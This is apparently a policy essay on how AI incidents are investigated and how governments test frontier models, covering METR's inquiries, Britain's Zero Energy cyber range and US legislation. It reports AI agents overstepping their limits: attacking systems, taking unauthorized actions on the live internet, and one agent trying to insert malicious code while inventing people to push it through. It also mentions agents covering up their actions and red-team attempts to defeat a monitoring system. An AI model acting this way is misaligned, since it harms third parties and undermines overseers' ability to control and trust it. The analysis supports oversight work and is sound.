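Some critics were glad that OpenAI had let in any outsiders but thought the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow. They asked why nobody from outside was examining the period when the agents controlled parts of OpenAI's own systems, and why the researchers could not ask whether the attack was part of a broader pattern.

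Wijk and colleagues took a more favorable view, calling OpenAI's cooperation an excellent precedent. They arrived while OpenAI was still investigating, its staff answered their questions during a very busy time, and it supplied more data each time they identified a gap. The report came out on August 26, about six weeks after the attack. Such speed is valuable because another accident can happen before an investigation ends, as the second MAX crash did while Indonesia was still investigating the first.

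But the researchers acknowledged a concern that if they were too hard on OpenAI, other developers might not invite outsiders in after a serious incident. They wrote that this had affected some of their judgment calls about drafting, editing and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the report's emphasis and tone, and the researchers made some changes in response.

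I think the critics are right about the scope, but the researchers were right to accept it. Three people with six days could not have also covered OpenAI's safeguards and training, and refusing the terms would have left the public with only OpenAI's account. But nothing required OpenAI to let anyone return to the remaining questions. Letting the company under investigation choose the dates could set a bad precedent if others copy it.

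There has been some progress on those questions. METR's *Updates* lists an October 2026 report on a three-week attempt by a METR employee and a Redwood employee to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several new weaknesses. The test covered some of what the July agreement had excluded, but METR had already run a similar test at Anthropic in March, so OpenAI might have agreed to this one anyway.

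In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) later questioned whether outside groups are ready for the larger role many people want to give them. Cotra worried that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An accountant can confirm a company's figures without publishing all its invoices, because other accountants know what the check involved. In a field without standard checks, other researchers need to see the evidence, so redactions do more harm.

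### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

METR negotiated broader terms for its next investigation, which would cover four incidents in which Claude had got into other organizations' systems during hacking exercises. The initial agreement ran for eight weeks, and the two sides could extend it. METR could look at transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic allowed its employees to share confidential information. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary.

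Preparing for METR had already helped, since it led Anthropic to the fourth incident, the January one that its first search had missed.

METR had not listed a report on the Claude incidents by November 23, and its home page featured none in early December. The inquiry may have been extended, or the report may still be in review. Until a report appears, the public has only Anthropic's analysis of why Claude acted as it did.

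Anthropic has meanwhile gone beyond short visits. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), in October it began giving a METR team access like that of its employees, to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. These evaluators are a little like the defense board's resident inspectors, who work at the weapons plants every day. But METR's access depends on Anthropic's continued agreement, whereas the defense board has a legal right to access, which the Energy Department still found ways to restrict.

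Deeper access has not always given the public more to read. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this confidential information could help other developers move faster. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see how much is missing, but they have to trust METR about what the missing evidence means. A report on the Claude incidents could have the same problem.

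### An investigator with legal powers

People have proposed a public investigator of software failures for at least a decade. In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman suggested a National Algorithms Safety Board, modeled partly on the National Transportation Safety Board. An investigator with the transportation board's subpoena power could have chosen its own dates at OpenAI and demanded the records from after July 13.

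The US government tried a weaker version for computer security in 2022, when it created the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts with no subpoena power. Two years later the panel blamed a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft for letting hackers into government email accounts. Microsoft had cooperated, so the panel did not need subpoena power to produce a harsh report. But the panel belonged to the Department of Homeland Security, which dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were examining another major intrusion.

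Congressional committees can issue subpoenas themselves. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that Senator Josh Hawley told OpenAI that a Senate subcommittee planned to investigate its role in the attack, and sent it 16 questions to answer by October 1. METR's president gave the Senate written testimony that September. A subcommittee could ask about OpenAI's safeguards and response, which Wijk and colleagues could not do. But it would need outside experts to make sense of 1,300 transcripts, and those experts would have to use an AI model.

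An investigator also has to know that an incident has occurred. PYMNTS describes a bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas that would require AI companies to notify the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering certain dangerous incidents. For the most serious threats, the department would have to tell Congress within 48 hours.

The start of the seven days would depend on what counts as discovering an incident. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took a week or more after the first signs of trouble to work out that the attackers were its own models. If the seven days start only when a company understands what its models have done, a company with poor monitoring gets more time.

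The investigator would also need to choose its cases. METR's review of four developers in early 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR wants companies to record all such incidents and investigate the most serious in depth. The National Transportation Safety Board can start from a crash that everyone knows about, but an AI investigator would often have to rely on the company's description to decide which cases were serious.

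There is a good argument for keeping this investigator separate from the groups that test models. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and published a summary on June 26. The agents began their attack on July 11. If METR had then investigated whether testing before release should have given a warning, it would have been judging its own work.

Britain's AI Security Institute has already been in a similar position. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise the institute ran, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time. It then investigated the incident itself and reported the problem openly, but a body with no part in the exercise would have been better placed to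 judge the exercise's setup.

Subpoenas cannot recover evidence that agents have altered or deleted. In October METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record AI behavior as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up what they do. A law on AI accidents could require developers to keep a copy of the records these tools produce where no agent can reach it, and to preserve any model involved in a serious incident. OpenAI says it encrypted its research model, so the model presumably still exists. An investigator with legal powers could have the model run again under tight security and do the experiments that Wijk and colleagues could not.

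## Government testing of AI models

Britain and the United States each have a government body that tests frontier AI models, often before release. Developers do not pay these bodies, so the testers cannot win repeat business by being lenient. But neither body can require developers to provide a model, and both belong to governments that want their countries' AI companies to succeed.

### The British and American testers

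Britain founded its AI Security Institute in 2023 from a taskforce to which it had committed £100 million. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the institute's mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and says the institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years.

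The US government's AI testing body began as the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Its funding has been insecure. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* reports that an executive order in June 2026 was meant to establish the office but could not fund it without Congress.

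Ministers and officials set up both bodies without a statute, so their successors could reorganize or close them. Neither has legal power to compel access to models or block a release. The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major models before and after release. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes CAISI as the federal government's voluntary testing ground.

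The White House may have more practical power than the government's testers do. A personal blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), says that the US government cut off access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026, and that access returned in July with the government involved. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. A developer that needs officials' goodwill may hand over a model even if no law requires it. But outsiders can hardly check how officials use this informal power, and the next administration may not use it at all.

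### How Britain organized the Zero Energy test

On December 1, 2026, the British institute published results for three OpenAI models on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. The range, called Zero Energy, imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute worked with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

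In earlier ranges, the institute planted a weak route for models to find, so those tests measured whether a model could find a weakness the institute already knew about. Zero Energy had no planted route, so a model could succeed by a method that nobody at the institute had imagined. The test therefore depends less on its builders' assumptions, which evaluators and developers often share.

The AI Security Institute needed OpenAI for nearly everything else. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that all three models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled. Without OpenAI's cooperation, the institute could have tested only the public versions, whose safeguards might have made the models look less capable than they were.

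Four days is a short time for a test like this. GPT-6 Astra, the older of the two Astra models, took a median of 42.6 hours to get through the network, so four days would have allowed about two runs in a row. The institute could have run several copies at once, but it would have had little time to notice a mistake and start again.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) discloses that a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login credentials, but they effectively started like an attacker who already had a foothold. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, and without the disclosure, readers could have concluded that they had broken in from outside, which the test did not show. The comparison between models is probably still useful, because the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every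 attempt.

The institute had earlier said that it disclosed its errors so that others could learn from them. The next version of the test will have one starting point outside the network and another with an existing foothold, which should measure breaking in separately from moving around once inside. The institute also disclosed the simulation's other limits. Nobody was defending the network, so the test could not show whether the models would have escaped detection.

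OpenAI had rated both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its own framework, and the institute said its results supported that rating. The institute had built the test itself, so this was a real check on OpenAI's claim. But OpenAI wrote the definition of "Critical" and decided what should follow from that rating. The company told The Guardian that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for higher-risk cybersecurity work. The public saw the institute's results about two weeks after that launch and months after the release of GPT-6 Astra.

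Building independent tests is also slow. The institute had expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time they tried. OpenAI released at least three leading models between July and November, a period about as long as the institute took to build the range. A government that wants a new test for each generation of models will need several teams building at once.

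### When the tester caused the incident

The AI Security Institute had a much more serious failure in July. Its *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which the institute tested seven models on two cyber ranges, for a total of 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for the code's approval, but a human maintainer refused to approve it.

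The activity began on July 25, but the institute's security staff did not notice it until July 28, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic. They stopped all the runs within an hour. General security monitoring had alerted them, because the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

Each additional tester is one more place where a capable model may run with its safeguards off, just as each extra engine in Sagan's example is one more that might catch fire. Each new tester therefore needs containment that works even if the model misbehaves, but the added risk is not a good reason to have only one tester.

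The institute had left internet access on so that agents could download tools. Accepting that risk was reasonable with earlier, weaker models, but it became a latent weakness as models improved. By the institute's own account, it did not revisit the decision quickly enough. It also noted that its settings were common among evaluators.

CyberScoop reported that on July 29, models under test at the private evaluator Irregular also reached the public internet through a misconfiguration and exploited a real website. A state institute, a private evaluator and two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had now all let agents with hacking tasks reach real systems. Having separate owners and managers did not prevent this, and employing more testers with the same habits would have produced more incidents.

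The institute promised tighter network controls, live monitoring and extra checks that its tasks were correctly set up. It also said it intended to have METR review the July incident, though the two had not settled the scope. In the Zero Energy test in November, internet access was off throughout, but the institute still misconfigured the starting point.

In response to the Irregular incident, OpenAI said it would assess outside testers' requests for internet access. This is prudent, but it also gives OpenAI more say over how others test its models.

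### Recruits, consent and national ambition

A government institute that tests frontier models for dangers has to hire people who understand the models, and many of those people have worked for developers. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became the British institute's chief scientist. Paul Christiano, now on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, led AI safety work at the American institute. It is much easier for a government to fund its testers without developers' money than to find experts who learned the subject somewhere else.

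Like METR, a government institute that depends on developers' consent may worry that a harsh finding will delay its access to the next model. Some of the British institute's findings also reach the public through the developer. For instance, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on the institute's tests of the model's alignment and of how well people can monitor it. The institute published its Zero Energy results itself, which makes them easier to trust.

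National ambition is harder to remove than either of these ties. In 2025 the department that houses the British institute signed partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI covering economic growth and public services as well as safety. A department that hopes a company will invest in Britain has some reason not to embarrass it. Britain's position is a little easier than America's because most of the models it tests come from foreign companies, so a warning about a model such as GPT-6.2 Astra does not set back a British company.

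### The Commerce Department's two interests

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose job is to help American business. This raises a problem like the dual mandate that led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission. When Lutnick reorganized the center in 2025, its announced duties included both testing models for national security risks and guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation.

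The lawmakers who want to give the department more authority see no conflict between safety and American leadership in AI. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the original FRONTIER Act, said it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and "ensure the United States remains the global leader in AI," according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). They have a point, since a catastrophe caused by an American model would badly damage the industry, much as Three Mile Island damaged the utilities. Earlier in 2026, the White House opposed creating any new federal body to write AI rules and preferred to use existing agencies.

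Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and dozens of other groups and individuals argued in a letter to the Senate that the government should set binding safety standards and that independent auditors should check models. They objected mainly to companies setting their own rules. But a government office can share the companies' interest in a fast release, so the letter's demand for independence applies to that office too.

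The conflict is fairly mild while CAISI only measures models, although the department could still delay or soften an unwelcome result. It would be much more serious if the same office could block a release. Like the nuclear commissioners, its officials would see the downsides of caution immediately but would never see the accidents it prevented. They would also worry about helping a Chinese competitor.

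Moving the work to another department might not help. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory testing by the Energy Department (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The department has nuclear and computing expertise, but it also develops technology and still regulates its own weapons plants.

The rules for appointing and dismissing the regulator may matter more than which department houses it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill's July text let the Commerce Secretary choose the under secretary in charge of AI regulation without the Senate confirmation that other Commerce under secretaries need. The post attributes this to a drafting quirk, since an earlier version gave the work to a CAISI director whom the secretary would also appoint. Either way, the regulator would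 answer to the official with the strongest interest in promoting the industry. A Senate-confirmed head with a fixed term and a duty to publish test results would be harder to pressure, though the president would still choose that person.

### The White House framework and its rivals

As of early December 2026, the United States relied on a voluntary White House framework. Curi reported in September that the White House wanted the industry to find ways to police itself. One official said that companies had the most expertise and could slow down their own models if they thought the situation was so dire. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to competitors that do not.

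Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

Three bills would go further by creating a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published another plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

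| Proposal | Who would test | What the government could stop |
|---|---|---|
| White House framework | CAISI by agreement, and auditors hired by developers | Nothing under the framework itself |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent verification organizations | Dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Any advanced model it had not approved |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Unacceptably dangerous models, and growth in capabilities beyond set limits |
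| Amodei's plan | Outside testers, and evaluators inside companies | Risky training |

The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so officials would have no fixed threshold for deciding that a model was dangerous. The Washington Examiner op-ed *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* had praised an earlier version of the bill because CAISI and other experts, not the company, would define acceptable risk. The SAFE AI Act would again require models to meet standards set by the government.

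FRONTIER and MONITOR would leave the testing to private verifiers, so companies could still shop for a lenient auditor. The July version of FRONTIER at least required annual reports from the Government Accountability Office on whether the audit industry was still independent of the developers, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. These reports might reveal capture, but Congress would have to act on them.

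Amodei's plan and the SAFE AI Act both address what happens before a model is released, as in the attack on Hugging Face. The Act would cover models that a company uses only internally and would let CAISI require human oversight of automated AI research. Amodei proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

A company's proposal is not evidence of what it will support in a bill. In October, a month before Amodei's plan, a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating leaked to the press. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent.

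Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. That is long enough to build, and perhaps use up, three ranges like Zero Energy, although the regulator would need some of the time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned about a proposal for federal rules that depended on tests and certified assessors that did not yet exist. It warned especially that Congress might override state laws before the federal replacement worked. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws, which removes much of that danger.

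### Evaluators who work inside the company

The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators would resemble the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors, who work at power plants. These inspectors can walk around the plant, read its records and notice that a repair has taken three weeks when the manager said two days. At an AI company, a resident evaluator could search the logs of internal models. A resident evaluator might have disagreed when OpenAI's staff decided in June to let a suspicious test continue.

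On-site inspectors can still miss dangers. The corrosion of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse was hard to see in normal operation, and the NRC's resident inspectors did not prevent it. An evaluator at an AI company may likewise miss a danger by reading the same dashboards as everyone else and sharing the general belief that small escapes are nothing to worry about.

Resident evaluators also need an enforceable right to what they request. The defense board lacked that right when the Energy Department refused its requests. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a bill that would let federal evaluators request companies' internal measurements of how much AI is speeding up their research. That power would be useful mainly if companies faced a penalty for refusing.

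People who work beside a company's staff for years may also come to see problems as the staff do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long limited the time an inspector can spend at one plant. Bank regulators face the same problem because their examiners work closely with the banks. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office repeated its concern that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many American banks, did not require the case managers on its supervisory teams to rotate, according to Sanneh's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* (2026).

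Rotating evaluators reduces capture, but it also means they know less about the company they are testing. If an evaluator needs six months to learn a company's systems, that takes up a quarter of a two-year posting but only a tenth of a five-year one. Staggering the postings would help, because a team of four that replaced one member each year would always have three people with at least a year's experience at the company, and nobody would stay more than four years.

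Moving evaluators between AI companies is more awkward than moving inspectors between nuclear plants, because inspectors learn few secrets that would help the next plant compete. An evaluator who had spent two years inside OpenAI would still know its training methods on arriving at Anthropic, and both companies would object. CAISI could instead bring evaluators back to its own office between postings to design tests and review findings from other companies, with the confidential details removed.

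Rotation also doesn't change what evaluators have in common when they are hired. If the government hires them all from the same few developers and research groups, a replacement may have the same blind spots as the person who left. A team that included a bank examiner or an accident investigator would take longer to train but might ask different questions.

### Testing military AI

The US military has had an independent tester since 1983, when Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The director reports directly to the defense secretary, bypassing the officials who buy weapons, and sends Congress a report every year. The law gives the director access to the Pentagon's records and generally bars a manufacturer's employees from conducting the operational tests of their own product.

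The Pentagon must complete realistic tests of a major weapon and receive its testing director's report before moving to full production. The secretary can still buy a weapon that tested badly, but Congress will know the results. CAISI has no comparable right to records, and no one is required to wait for its results.

Military AI needs operational testing, in which ordinary users work with the whole system under realistic conditions, because a model that does well in a laboratory may fail as part of a larger system. Officers using it to pick targets may be tired and short of time, and some of their intelligence may be years old. A test of the model alone would not show whether they would catch its mistakes.

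The law's timing fits AI less well than it fits missiles. A missile goes into full production once, while a company can replace the model inside a targeting system every few months, and the military may be buying access to software that has no production line. The Pentagon could fix this by requiring a new test whenever the underlying model changes significantly, but that would require many more testers.

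The director's independence does not guarantee that the office will have those testers. The law calls for sufficient staff but does not set a number, and the office is part of the department whose weapons it tests. A defense secretary who wanted to field AI quickly could give the office too few people to use its legal powers, without changing the powers themselves.
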